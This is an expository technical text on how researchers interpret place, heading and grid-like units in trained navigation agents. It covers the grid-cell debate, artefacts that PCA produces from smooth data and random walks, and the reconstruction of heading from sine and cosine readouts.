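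Trained agents easily produce such samples, since an agent that always heads for the same corner crosses most of the floor in a similar direction. Walls also skew which directions are sampled. Cueva and Wei's simulated animal chose a new direction whenever its next step would have taken it through a wall, so it rarely faced east beside the east wall. A unit tuned to west would be unusually active there and could look like a border unit. Cueva and Wei suggest that border units may form because of how the animal moves near walls.

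The remedy is to sample all headings at all positions, for example by recording from the lattice of points described earlier. With 100 samples in each cell of the table above, the east unit averages 0.5 in both rooms, and the left-room unit averages 0.5 at both headings. If only recorded walks are available, the researcher can average within each heading first and then weight all headings equally. This corrects uneven sampling but can't fill an empty cell, such as the one for facing east in the right room, where the unit's activation was never recorded.

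If an agent has memory, its features depend on both where it is and how it got there, so the researcher has to vary the routes it takes to each place.

Even balanced samples can produce a misleading label. For example, a unit might be 1 when a wall is less than a metre straight ahead and 0 otherwise. With four headings sampled equally in a square room, its averaged map is 0.25 along the walls, 0.5 in the corners and 0 in the middle. It looks like a border unit, but it encodes an agent-centred distance. Separate maps for each heading reveal this, because the bright strip moves from wall to wall as the heading changes.

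### Place and heading units in trained agents

In the Morris water maze test, a mouse swims in cloudy water until it finds a hidden platform. Liu and Borisyuk simulated this test in two dimensions. Their agent saw the colour and distance of the walls along 12 lines of sight spanning about 57 degrees. Its network had 16 units per layer, including a recurrent layer for memory, and was trained for 3 million steps. In most experiments, the agent's only landmark was a small poster on the north wall.

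The researchers ran each agent from 216 starting points to draw the maps, 100 chosen at random and 116 along the walls with the agent facing the centre. They mapped the layer just after the memory because its maps looked the most compelling, so the results may not be typical of the network. They scored each map by how well its above-average and below-average points formed separate patches.

Agents with higher scores for position and heading reached the platform directly more often, and the link was stronger for heading. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that heading mattered more because the platform was always in the south-east corner. The heading result could also be an artefact of sampling, because the samples came from each agent's own behaviour, and an agent that goes straight to the platform mostly faces south-east on the way. If the code followed the printed formula, even a unit with constant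 activation would get a high heading score in such an agent.

Extra training objectives also raised the scores. Among agents trained to predict categories, those that predicted which quarter of the arena they were in had the highest position scores. Objectives about heading, such as predicting which wall the agent faced, produced the strongest heading tuning. Both scores changed little after about the first million steps, but navigation kept improving.

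Liu and Borisyuk's 2024 study examined this order of events more closely. The agent had to reach an invisible target at the end of a corridor, either by a long route or through a shortcut that was open in only some episodes and otherwise blocked by a pink wall. The researchers tested each agent at 36 points in training, from the same 50 starting positions with the shortcut open and again with it closed. They mapped the 64 units of the memory layer on a 30 by 30 grid and rescaled each map to unit variance. They then scored each map by averaging the standard deviation within every 5 by 5 window, so a low score means a spatially consistent map.

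The maps became consistent early in training, when the agents mastered the long route, but shortcut use kept improving long afterwards. It reached nearly 100% in agents that had encountered an open shortcut in at least 30% of training episodes, and about 50% in those that had encountered one in 10%. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that consistent spatial units are necessary for basic navigation but not sufficient for advanced strategies.

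The evidence supports "not sufficient" well, but "necessary" rests on a correlation. More consistent behaviour might also explain why the maps became more consistent. An agent that follows the same route every time faces roughly the same way whenever it passes a given spot, so even a unit that encodes only heading produces a smooth map.

An averaged map mixes activity from different routes, so a unit that depends on both place and route may look merely noisy. In the same study, the memory layer's overall activity at similar positions below the corridor differed depending on whether the agent was about to take the long route or the shortcut. This difference grew as the agents got better at using the shortcut. It also appeared when the researchers analysed only episodes with the shortcut open, so the pink wall can't fully explain it.

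Lin and colleagues built an agent whose memory makes place-like units likely. At each step, it reduces the camera image to 16 features, of which only about 2.5% are active on average. Each feature triggers a fixed chain of 71 units, and the activity moves one unit along the chain at every step. They compared this agent with one that had about as many parameters but used an LSTM, a standard trainable memory network.

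| Input to the memory | Built-in sequences: success rate | LSTM: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse (about 2.5% active) | 86% | 56% |
| Dense | 71% | 93% |

The sequence agent developed compact place fields. The LSTM agent with dense input did not, yet it had the highest success rate, so an agent can navigate well without units that look like place cells. The LSTM's output as a whole still carried some spatial information, because its activity at two places was less similar the further apart they were, though this effect varied with direction.

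The place fields in the sequence agent also depend on the paths it usually takes. A unit 40 steps along a chain becomes active 40 steps after a particular sight, so its activity corresponds to one place only if the agent usually takes the same path from there. Spatial information, which measures in bits per step how much a unit's activity indicates about location, peaked about 16 steps along the chain and then declined. Lin and colleagues explain that activity late in the chain stays informative only if the agent settles into consistent paths.

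They also tested whether the score identifies units that matter to the agent. In a later layer, they shuffled the output weights of the 32 units with the most spatial information. The success rate fell by 4.9%, and the average route grew from 1,065 to 2,794 frames. Shuffling the weights of the 32 units with the least spatial information had no harmful effect. This suggests that the agent relies on the high-scoring units, but not necessarily because they are spatial. A nearly silent unit has a low score in bits per step, and shuffling its weights would change little whether or not it is spatially tuned.

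### The dispute over grid cells

The best-known claim about spatial units in artificial agents comes from Banino and colleagues at DeepMind. They first trained a network to do path integration, which means tracking its position from its own speed and turning, in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. After 15 seconds of movement, its average error was 16 cm, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network.

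They then searched a layer of 512 units for grid cells, using the gridness score. To compute it, a researcher slides a copy of a unit's map over the original and records the correlation at each shift. For a perfect grid, the resulting correlations have six peaks around the centre, so the pattern looks the same when rotated by 60 degrees but not by 30. The gridness score measures this difference.

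By this score, 129 units (25.2%) were grid-like. Another 10.2% resembled head-direction cells, 8.7% resembled border cells, and a few resembled place cells. The result was stable over 100 retrainings, which averaged 23% grid-like units. Grid-like units appeared only when the network was trained with dropout or a similar constraint. Dropout sets a random half of the layer's units to zero at each training step.

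The researchers trained the network on position and heading by giving it, at every step, the correct activity of simulated place and head-direction cells to imitate. This training makes it unsurprising that the layer encodes both, so the surprising claim is about how it encodes them.

The researchers next built the network into a reinforcement learning agent that also received camera images. The agent stored the layer's activity whenever it reached a goal and used that pattern to find its way back. When the researchers replaced the stored pattern with one from another location, the agent went to that location and circled it. They report that silencing the quarter of the stored pattern's units with the highest gridness scores harmed navigation more than silencing a random quarter.

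The substitution is strong evidence that the agent uses the position information in this layer. However, reward did not shape the layer, because no training signals passed between the navigation part of the agent and the position-tracking network. The experiment therefore doesn't show that learning from reward produces grid units.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) challenged the idea that path integration gives rise to grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration with different architectures, settings and training targets. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 cm, but few developed grid-like units, even though a network needed only one high-scoring unit to be counted as having them.

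Whether grids appeared depended most on the form of the target. Networks that had to output plain coordinates, or simulated place cells with simple bell-shaped fields, developed no grids. Grids appeared when the simulated place cells had a particular ring of inhibition around each field, which real place cells lack. The width of these fields also determined the spacing of the grid. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that researchers had, in effect, built the grids into the task.

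They also criticise the gridness score, which can be high for a map with triangular symmetry but no repeating pattern. Banino and colleagues set their threshold so that about 5% of shuffled maps would pass, or about 26 of 512, far fewer than the 129 units that passed. But according to Dorrell and Whittington, later work by Sorscher and colleagues raised the concern that these units are no more grid-like than smoothed noise. Smoothed noise is a harder test than shuffled maps because its blobs are similar in size and can look fairly regular by chance.

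Other studies partly support both sides. Cueva and Wei got grid-like units from a network that output plain coordinates, but the pattern followed the shape of the arena, with rectangular grids in a square one. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports grid-like units in a convolutional network that had no memory and navigated by vision alone, so neither memory nor path integration is essential. The pattern was hexagonal at a low learning rate with strict limits on the size of each training update, and square at a higher learning rate, so the geometry depends on settings unrelated to navigation.

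Sorscher and colleagues replied to the 2022 critique, and the critics responded. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) concluded that grid cells in the brain probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

Dorrell and Whittington's review of July 2026 is more optimistic. They argue that grids emerge fairly reliably when a network has to integrate its path and encode position accurately under biological constraints, mainly that activity stays low and never goes negative. They think the unrealistic place cells are a serious objection, but the need for finely tuned settings is not a fatal one, because the brain could use those settings. According to the journal's assessment, the evidence for the path-integration account is less definitive than the review sometimes suggests.

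Most of the 11,000 networks tracked their position to within 10 cm, but few had any unit that qualified as a grid cell. The review also describes networks that have grid units but track their position with other, band-like units, and can do so without the grid units. The absence of grid units is therefore very weak evidence that a navigation agent doesn't encode position.

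## Projecting features onto principal components

A feature extractor with 512 outputs would need 512 floor-plan maps, and a pattern that involves many outputs may not be visible on any of them. Researchers therefore often run principal component analysis (PCA) first. PCA combines the features into new ones, called components, and ranks them by how much they vary across the samples. Researchers then map only the first few components.

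These maps will show position and heading if the two cause much of the variation in the features, but can miss them completely if they cause little, even when a simple readout would recover both. PCA also turns almost any smoothly varying data into regular waves, so a neat pattern on the floor plan is weaker evidence of what a network has learned than it appears to be.

### How the calculation works

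Suppose a researcher has N samples of d features each, and f(t) is the feature vector of sample t. PCA takes four steps:

1. Centre the features by subtracting each one's mean over all samples. Call the result x(t).
2. Form the covariance matrix C = (1/N) Σ x(t) x(t)ᵀ. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of centred features i and j, so the diagonal contains the variances.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions v that C stretches without turning: C v = λ v. Scale each one to length 1 and sort them by λ, largest first.
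4. Project every sample onto them: zₖ(t) = vₖ · x(t).

The score zₖ(t) is a weighted sum of the centred features, and it sets the colour of sample t on the map of component k. The variance of these scores equals λₖ. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, define the first component as the direction in which the data vary most. Each later component is the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to all earlier ones.

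In a simple example, an extractor has two features, and the agent faces east or west in a bright or dark room.

| Room | Heading | Features | Centred | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | East | (7, 6) | (2, 1) | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| Bright | West | (6, 7) | (1, 2) | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| Dark | East | (4, 3) | (−1, −2) | −2.12 | 0.71 |
| Dark | West | (3, 4) | (−2, −1) | −2.12 | −0.71 |

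The two features each have a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 2. The first eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 4.5, and the second is (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.5. The first component is the scaled sum of the two features and depends only on the room. The second is their scaled difference and depends only on heading. Both original features mix room and heading, so the component maps are easier to read than the feature maps.

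The explained variance of a set of components is the sum of their λ values divided by the sum of all λ values. In this example, the first component explains 4.5/5, or 90%. This fraction also measures how well the components reconstruct the features, so using only the first component leaves a squared error of 10% of the total variance.

PCA leaves some choices open. If v satisfies C v = λ v, so does −v, so the sign of a component is arbitrary, as it is for slow features. If two eigenvectors v₁ and v₂ have the same λ, then

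C (v₁ cos α + v₂ sin α) = λ (v₁ cos α + v₂ sin α)

for every angle α. The data then determine the plane that contains the two components, but not the axes within it. Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties cause much the same trouble. Components that explain 20.1% and 19.9% of the variance may come out rotated when the researcher repeats the analysis on a new walk.

### PCA on pixels and PCA on a network's outputs

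Lange and colleagues used PCA for two purposes. For one agent, PCA was the feature extractor and reduced each image to 32 scores, which were all the agent received. For the agent with NatureCNN, they used PCA to choose what to map from the network's features, but the agent itself used all 512 outputs.

| Rooms | Variance kept by 32 pixel components | Variance kept by first 6 NatureCNN components |
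|---|---|---|
| Star maze | 81.9% | 68% |
| WallGap | 92.2% | 89% |
| FourColoredRooms | 91.0% | 75% |

When PCA is the feature extractor, the agent receives only the 32 pixel scores, so it couldn't get heading from its features if heading were missing from all of them. With NatureCNN, PCA is used only to display the features. The maps show six components, but the agent still has the other 506 directions, so its features may encode heading even if none of the six maps shows it.

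The two columns of percentages aren't comparable because they are shares of different totals. The 89% for WallGap means that NatureCNN's 512 outputs vary mostly along six directions, not that six maps show 89% of what the network encodes.

The images mostly contain large, evenly textured surfaces. Neighbouring pixels on such a surface change together when the agent moves, so PCA needs only a few components to describe the changes. This makes the explained variance of the pixel components less surprising than Lange and colleagues find it.

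### Variance is not information

Suppose scene brightness makes one feature vary with a standard deviation of 10, and a separate heading signal makes another vary with a standard deviation of 1. Their variances are 100 and 1, so the first principal component is brightness. It explains 100/101, or 99%, of the variance but contains no information about heading. A linear readout could still recover the heading signal perfectly by giving the weaker feature a larger weight.

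*Structural and dynamical strategies to prevent runaway excitation in reservoir computing* studies reservoir computers, which are fixed recurrent networks with a trained linear readout. The components of the network's activity differed in size by many orders of magnitude. When the researchers rescaled each component to the same range, some of the weak ones clearly followed the input signal. The rescaling was fair because the readout is insensitive to such differences in size.

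The same thing could easily happen with NatureCNN. Suppose six properties of the scene, such as wall colour and the amount of floor in view, each cause 12% of the variance in its 512 outputs, the cosine and sine of heading cause 1% each, and the remaining 26% is spread evenly over the other directions. The first six components would then explain 72% of the variance, close to the real figures, but none of their maps would show heading, because it would be entirely in the seventh and eighth components.

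In Lange and colleagues' WallGap, the skyscraper that distinguishes the two rooms can fill only a small part of the image, so it contributes little to the pixel variance. Much of that contribution could be in the 7.8% of the variance that the 32 components leave out.

The red cube is an even clearer case because the images used to fit PCA didn't contain it, so it caused none of the variance that the components were chosen to capture. The PCA agent in StarMazeArm still walked to the cube whenever it was visible. A red patch in the image shifts the scores on those components, and the agent learned to respond to the shift.

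A high percentage doesn't make the features useful either. In StarMazeArm, agents needed 773 steps on average to reach the target when they used the 32 pixel components, but only 69 when they used 32 slow features of the same images.

Some researchers divide every feature by its standard deviation before PCA, so that no feature dominates because of its scale. In the brightness example, this would give both features a variance of 1, so PCA could return any two perpendicular mixtures of brightness and heading. Standardising can help PCA pick up an informative feature with low variance, but it can also give more weight to a feature that is mostly noise.

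Unlike PCA, slow feature analysis (SFA) first rescales the data so that the variance is the same in every direction. It then takes the differences between successive samples, runs PCA on those differences, and keeps the components with the *least* variance. Because of the rescaling, a weak heading signal is as likely to be kept as a strong brightness signal, provided it changes slowly. Explained variance can't rank the slow features, since they all have a variance of 1.

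### Why heading comes out as a wave

An agent stands in the middle of a square room with a different object in each corner. When it faces a wall, it sees the two objects at the ends of that wall. It has four features, one for each object, which are 1 when the object is visible and 0 when it is hidden. If the similarity of two headings is the fraction of visible objects they share, it is 1 for the same heading, 0.5 for headings 90 degrees apart, and 0 for opposite headings.

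PCA can start from a table of similarities between samples. If X is a matrix with one centred sample per row, then XXᵀ is this table, and XᵀX is the covariance matrix apart from a constant factor. The two have the same non-zero eigenvalues. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, use XXᵀ because each of its eigenvectors gives every sample's score on a component, up to scale.

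In the example, each row of the table averages 0.5, and centring the features subtracts 0.5 from every entry:

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 180° | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The cosines of the four headings are (1, 0, −1, 0). Multiplying the table by this vector leaves it unchanged, so the cosine is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The same is true of the sine, (0, 1, 0, −1). The only other pattern with zero mean is the alternating one, (1, −1, 1, −1), which has eigenvalue 0. The cosine and sine of heading therefore share all the variance equally. Because their eigenvalues are equal, PCA could also return two waves that peak at 45 and 135 degrees.

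This calculation doesn't depend on a task, a reward or a trained network. Any extractor with the same similarities would give the same result, even one trained for something unrelated to navigation or one with random weights.

The cosine and sine come first for any similarity values, as long as a quarter turn changes the features less than a half turn does. Let p be the similarity of headings 90 degrees apart and q that of opposite headings. The cosine and sine each have eigenvalue 1 − q, and the alternating pattern has eigenvalue 1 − 2p + q, so the cosine and sine have the larger eigenvalue whenever p is greater than q.

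In a long corridor, this condition can fail because the views toward its two ends look alike. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.8, the alternating pattern explains 78% of the variance. The first component is then still a wave, but with two cycles per turn. It distinguishes looking along the corridor from looking at its walls, but has the same value for both directions of travel.

With more headings, if they are evenly spaced and similarity depends only on the angle between them, the components are cosines and sines of the heading and its multiples. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives the general form for physics models on a lattice whose sites are all statistically alike. The principal components are approximately waves across the lattice, and each component's variance is approximately the mean squared amplitude of its wave in the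 data. The approximation improves with the number of samples.

In a blog demonstration, Konstantin (2012) generated one random signal of 250 values, made 1,000 copies, and shifted each by a random amount, wrapping the end round to the beginning. The principal components of the copies were sine and cosine waves. An agent with a 360-degree view that turns on the spot would collect the same kind of data, since every turn shifts its panorama sideways.

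These results help explain why a linear readout in Lange and colleagues' study recovered heading about as well from the 32 pixel components as from the slow features, even though PCA makes no use of time. PCA can find cosines and sines of heading as long as nearby headings produce similar images.

### Waves across the floor plan

Position also produces waves, but a corridor has ends, whereas a circle of headings does not. Take four evenly spaced spots along a corridor, and let the squared distance between two feature vectors grow in proportion to the distance between the spots. After centring, PCA gives three components:

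| Component | Pattern along the corridor | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.38, −0.92, 0.92, −0.38 | 12% |

These are samples of cosines with one, two and three half-waves between the ends. With more spots, the first component's share falls towards 61%. Other smooth similarities bend the waves a little and change the percentages, but the components usually still run from broad patterns to fine ones.

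In a rectangular room, the components are roughly products of waves along the two sides. In a room 6 metres by 4, the first map would typically be a gradient from one short wall to the other, and the second a gradient between the long walls. Later maps would divide the floor into patches like a chessboard. A reader who didn't know this might conclude that the network had learned a coordinate system and then a set of regions.

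In first-person images, a turn usually changes the image far more than a step does. Much of the pixel variance therefore follows heading, and wave patterns across the floor appear only in later components. This may be why Lange and colleagues saw heading in the second pixel component in WallGap, but only noisy location patterns.

Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed neuroscientists that PCA produces oscillating components from data that are smooth in time or space, and from copies of a brief signal shifted in time, even if nothing in the data oscillates. In their commentary on the paper, Dyer and Kording add that very different datasets can have identical principal components. They illustrate this with three sets of points, one of which traces the outline of a dinosaur. Researchers therefore can't use the components alone to infer what generated the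 data.

Geneticists had encountered the spatial version of the problem earlier. In many species, individuals that live close together are genetically similar. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) explains that this local similarity alone creates periodic shapes on geographic maps of the components, and that researchers can mistake these shapes for traces of particular migrations. Its method models the local similarity explicitly and corrects for it.

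### The waves that slow feature analysis predicts

Slow features also form waves, which can be ranked by the slowness formula of Franzius and colleagues, given earlier. Their derivation assumes that every combination of position and heading produces a different image. Any function of the image can then be written as a function g(x, y, φ) of position and heading, without reference to pixels. How fast g changes depends on how steep it is at each place and how quickly the animal moves there.

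Finding the slowest functions then becomes an eigenvalue problem of the same form as finding the vibrations of a drumhead. For an animal that moves evenly through a room with sides a and b, the solutions are, up to scale,

g(x, y, φ) = cos(lπx/a) · cos(mπy/b) · cos(nφ − φ₀)

where l, m and n count waves as in the slowness formula and are not all zero, and φ₀ is arbitrary. The slope of each wave is zero at the walls. Nothing in the formula depends on what the room looks like. Only the shape of the room and the animal's movements matter.

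The theory also predicts narrower waves where the animal moves slowly, for example near walls. Finer detail at the edge of a map may therefore reflect the animal's speed.

In their simulations, Franzius and colleagues added a final step that finds combinations of the slow features that are usually close to zero and only occasionally large. This step turned position waves into units that respond in one compact patch, like place cells, and heading waves into units with a single preferred direction. Because the step is linear, the patches carry the same information as the waves and are no better evidence that the features encode position.

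### A walk across the floor and a walk through feature space

The best-known mathematics of wave artefacts concerns random walks. In a random walk, each point equals the previous one plus an independent random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied such walks in spaces with many more dimensions than the walk has steps. They proved that in a long walk of n steps, the scores on component k follow

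zₖ(t) ∝ cos(πkt/n)

and that component k explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second, and 12 components are enough for about 95%. In a simulation with 1,000 steps and 10,000 dimensions, the observed curves were almost indistinguishable from the predicted ones.

The percentages match those of the corridor because in a high-dimensional random walk, too, the squared distance between two points grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. Moore and Ahmed (2017) had reached roughly 60% a year earlier in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, where they argued that the evolution of a flu virus could appear two-dimensional when it really involved at least ten dimensions.

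Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2u = 2 cos² u − 1. The walk therefore appears to move one way along the second axis, turn round halfway and come back, although every step was random. The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* shows this with simulated walks. The walk looks aimless in five dimensions but moves steadily from left to right in 500. In earlier research, the post's author had mistaken such a curve for a hidden bias in a sampling program. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* describes a 2016 paper on neural network training that found similar loops and could not easily explain them.

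In all these cases, the high-dimensional vector itself takes random steps. An agent walking randomly across a floor, however, changes only two coordinates and a heading, and it keeps returning to places it has already visited. If the features depend only on the current image, as they do for every extractor that Lange and colleagues compared, they return to their old values whenever the agent returns to an old view, so they can't drift away. Any waves in the principal components of these features are waves over the floor or the circle of headings, and the formula for waves over time doesn't apply.

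The formula can apply to an agent with memory, such as a recurrent agent whose memory vector takes an independent random step at every moment while the agent walks once along a corridor at constant speed. The first principal component of the memory follows half a cosine over time, and therefore also along the corridor, since position increases steadily with time. A straight-line fit from this component to position would explain about 99% of the variance in position, although the memory does not depend on the agent's position. The fit would fail on a second walk because the random steps would lead the memory elsewhere.

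Drift matters less when the memory fades faster. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied walks in which the vector loses a fraction α of its length at every step before the random part is added. Over 1,000 steps, the cosine curves were almost unchanged at α = 0.0001, began to deform visibly at 0.001, and were unrecognisable at 0.1. A memory that fades within about ten steps, as it does at α = 0.1, should therefore not produce these waves in a long recording.

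### Waves can still carry position

A wave pattern can still carry real information about position or heading. In the example with four objects, the cosine and sine determine the heading. In the corridor, the first component decreases steadily from one end to the other, so its value identifies the spot. Drift that happens to line up with position is well described as an "artefact", but the word is a poor fit for a wave that has the same values each time the agent returns to a place.

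*The Genetic Structure of the Swedish Population* coloured a map of Sweden by each person's score on the first principal component of the genetic data, which revealed a gradient from north to south. The scores correlated strongly with latitude, which accounted for 54% of their variance (R² = 0.54). PCA would be expected to produce such a gradient when people who live near each other are genetically similar, but the gradient still carries a good deal of information about where people live.

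A clean, repeatable wave is reasonable evidence that the features contain position information and that at least part of it is linearly readable, because the component is a weighted sum of the features. But the wave doesn't establish its cause. If a navigation agent's features change smoothly as it moves, waves will appear whether or not training has made the features more useful for navigation. The number of patches on a map and the distance between them are also poor clues to what the network has learned, since they may follow from the shape of the room.

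### Checks on a wave pattern

A comment on *The purposeful drunkard* proposes a permutation test, in which the researcher scrambles the data many times to destroy their correlations, runs PCA on each scrambled version, and compares the eigenvalues with those of the real data. This is a useful first check, but scrambling also destroys smoothness, so any smooth data will pass the test, even if they have no other structure.

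A harder test is to simulate smooth data by replacing the 512 features with 512 random functions of position and heading that vary about as gradually as the real features, evaluating them at the recorded positions, and running the same PCA. If the resulting maps look like the network's, the waves are evidence only of smoothness. For an agent with memory, the simulation should also include random walks with the same number of steps.

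Another option is to keep the scores in order and shift them along the recorded walk by a random number of steps. This preserves the smoothness of the scores over time but breaks their link with position. If the shifted scores match the floor plan nearly as well as the real ones, the real scores' match is probably a coincidence between two slowly changing signals.

Moore and Ahmed suggest fitting PCA to the first half of a walk and projecting the second half onto the same components. In their simulated random walks with 100 dimensions, the first component's dominance largely disappeared in the second half. For a navigation agent, the researcher can also compare the maps from the two halves. If the agent covers the whole floor in each half, features that depend on position should give the same map both times, while a drifting memory should give different maps.

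Retraining the agent from other random seeds shows whether a pattern was luck. Components can differ between runs in sign, order and rotation, so comparing the third component of one agent with the third of another makes little sense. It is better to measure how well the first six components of one agent jointly predict each of the first six of the other on the same images. A pattern that appears across seeds could still be caused by smoothness, because all the agents see the same smoothly changing views.

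Later components are also worth checking, especially before concluding that a network does not encode heading, because NatureCNN's first six components leave up to 32% of the variance unexplained.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, applied several of these precautions to a different problem. They trained transformers on regression tasks and used PCA to track how the networks' outputs changed during training. The first two components explained only 27.5% of the variance, and the second had a turning point of a kind that random walks also produce. They interpreted the turning point as real only because it coincided with the point when each network's error on unfamiliar tasks was lowest, which they measured independently. With four components, the turn was sharpest in a plot of the second against the fourth.

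They also found that the curves changed noticeably depending on which training steps were included. The same issue arises with features collected across a floor plan, because PCA gives every sample equal weight. If the agent spends most of its time in one room, the components will mainly describe differences within that room.

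## Reconstructing heading from sine and cosine

Principal components can miss heading even when a weighted sum of the features would recover it. Fitting a linear readout is a direct way to search for such a sum. Researchers usually predict the sine and cosine of the heading separately, then convert the two predictions back into an angle.

### Why the raw angle is a bad target

When an agent turns from 359 degrees to 1 degree, its view barely changes. If an extractor computes the same features at both headings, a regression must predict the same value for both. The value with the smallest squared error is their average, 180 degrees, which is the opposite direction.

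Headings far from zero suffer as well. Suppose the features are simply the cosine and sine of the heading φ, so that they determine it exactly. If all headings are equally common, the best weighted sum for predicting the raw angle is

prediction = 180° − 114.6° × sin φ

The regression's predicted heading always lies between 65 and 295 degrees. It is wrong by 180 degrees when the agent faces 0 degrees, and by about 48 degrees on average. A researcher who tried only this regression would conclude that the features encode heading poorly.

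Networks that learn to output an angle have the same difficulty. In *Direct learning of home vector direction for insect-inspired robot navigation* (2024), a small convolutional network predicted the direction of a robot's home poorly as a single angle, so the researchers had it predict a vector instead. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trained 16 network architectures to estimate how far a photograph had been rotated. The median architecture had an average error of 15.4 degrees when it output a single angle and 2.6 degrees when it output a cosine and a sine. The single-angle networks did badly even though their training loss treated 359 degrees and 1 degree as close together. Part of the reason is that a single number has to jump at some point as the angle goes around the circle, such as from 359 back to 0.

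The jump does no harm if the angles stay away from it. *IP-GNO* (2026), a method for estimating voltage angles in power grids, has nearly the same error with both formats, 0.071 degrees for the raw angle and 0.075 for sine and cosine. But an agent that turns on the spot crosses the jump once per full turn.

### Two regressions and an arctangent

Let f be the feature vector. The researcher fits two linear regressions to the same samples, one for the sine of the heading and one for the cosine:

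ŝ = p · f + p₀

ĉ = q · f + q₀

The weights p and q and the constants p₀ and q₀ come from the fit. The reconstructed heading is then

φ̂ = atan2(ŝ, ĉ)

The two-argument arctangent, atan2, gives the direction from the origin to the point (ĉ, ŝ). It uses the signs of both numbers, so it can distinguish 45 from 225 degrees, which have the same ratio ŝ/ĉ and therefore the same ordinary arctangent. The results of atan2 run from −180 to 180 degrees, so the researcher adds 360 to the negative ones.

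Lange and colleagues instead used regressions to predict sin(φ − π) and cos(φ − π), where π radians is half a turn. The arctangent then returns φ − π, and adding π recovers the heading. For a heading of 350 degrees, the arctangent gives 170, and adding 180 gives 350. With this shift, the results run from 0 to 360 degrees without further correction. The shift does not affect accuracy, because it only reverses the signs of the sine and cosine.

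The two outputs are usually too small in magnitude, because noise in the features pulls a regression's predictions towards the average. But if both shrink by the same proportion, the angle doesn't change. Suppose the true heading is 350 degrees, with a sine of −0.17 and a cosine of 0.98, and the regressions output −0.12 and 0.70. Both outputs are about 30% too small, but atan2(−0.12, 0.70) is −9.7 degrees, or 350.3, so the error is only 0.3 degrees.

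Shrinking the sine and cosine by different amounts changes the reconstructed heading. At 45 degrees, both are 0.71. If the readout halves only the sine, the result is atan2(0.35, 0.71), or 26.6 degrees. Halving the sine at every heading leaves the reconstruction correct at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, but causes errors of up to 19.5 degrees in between. This could happen if the features encode the east-west component of heading better than the north-south component. In the extreme case, where the features encode the cosine but nothing about the sine, the reconstruction is always 0 or 180 degrees and its average error is 45 degrees.

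Some systems store heading as a cosine and a sine by design. *RingNav* (2026) stores its heading estimate this way and rotates the pair by each turn it detects in the camera images. Recovering the heading from the pair requires only the arctangent.

### The length of the output vector

The arctangent uses only the direction of the arrow. Its length, √(ŝ² + ĉ²), is a rough sign of how certain the reconstruction is.

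If the same features occur at several headings, the outputs with the smallest squared error are the average sine and cosine of those headings. This is the same averaging of arrows as in the score for heading tuning. If the features occur equally often at 20 and 60 degrees, the average arrow points to 40 degrees and has a length of 0.94. For 0 and 90 degrees, the length drops to 0.71. For 0 and 180 degrees, the two arrows cancel and the length is zero.

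A direction computed from a zero-length arrow has no meaning, as *Entrainment of traveling waves to rhythmic motor acts* (2016) notes in its summary of circular statistics. In practice, a little noise keeps the outputs from being exactly zero, and atan2 turns that noise into a definite but arbitrary heading. An agent in the middle of a room whose two halves look identical would produce such cases. The arrow's length helps the researcher find them. *Learning to Estimate Photospheric Vector Fields from Line-of-Sight Magnetograms* (2025) similarly uses one minus the length of the average arrow to measure uncertainty in predicted directions of the Sun's magnetic field.

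For a linear readout, the arrow's length is only a rough guide to uncertainty about the heading. A weighted sum of the features may not be able to produce the ideal averages, and penalties on large weights shorten every arrow. The length can also exceed 1. In the earlier corridor example, where the product of two features gives the heading, a linear readout outputs zero everywhere even though the features leave no uncertainty. A sensible check is to sort the held-out samples by arrow length and see whether shorter arrows have larger errors.

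If opposite headings look alike throughout an environment, the researcher can predict sin 2φ and cos 2φ instead, doubling the angle as for the tuning score. Halving the reconstructed angle gives the line along which the agent is looking, but not which way along it. *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) doubles the angle for the same reason when measuring how vision networks respond to striped patterns, which have the same orientation after half a turn.

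### Angular error and the points in the corners

An ordinary difference between two angles would count 359 and 1 degree as 358 degrees apart. The angular error goes the shorter way round:

error = min(|φ̂ − φ|, 360° − |φ̂ − φ|)

with both angles between 0 and 360 degrees. It ranges from 0 to 180. A random guess is equally likely to have any error in this range, so the chance level is 90 degrees. An average well above 90 is worse than guessing and means that the predictions tend to point the wrong way.

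Always guessing the same heading also gives an average error of 90 degrees if the agent faces all directions equally often. But if its headings are spread evenly over a 60-degree sector, always guessing the middle gives an average error of only 15 degrees. A trained agent that heads for the same corner in every episode might have a similarly narrow range of headings, so the best constant guess is a fairer baseline than 90 degrees.

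The average can also hide a mix of small errors and complete reversals. Suppose a readout is off by 2 degrees on 95% of samples and points the opposite way on the rest. Its average error is 10.9 degrees, although its median error is 2. In a plot of reconstructed heading against true heading, accurate predictions lie along the diagonal, while reversed ones form two parallel lines half a turn above and below it.

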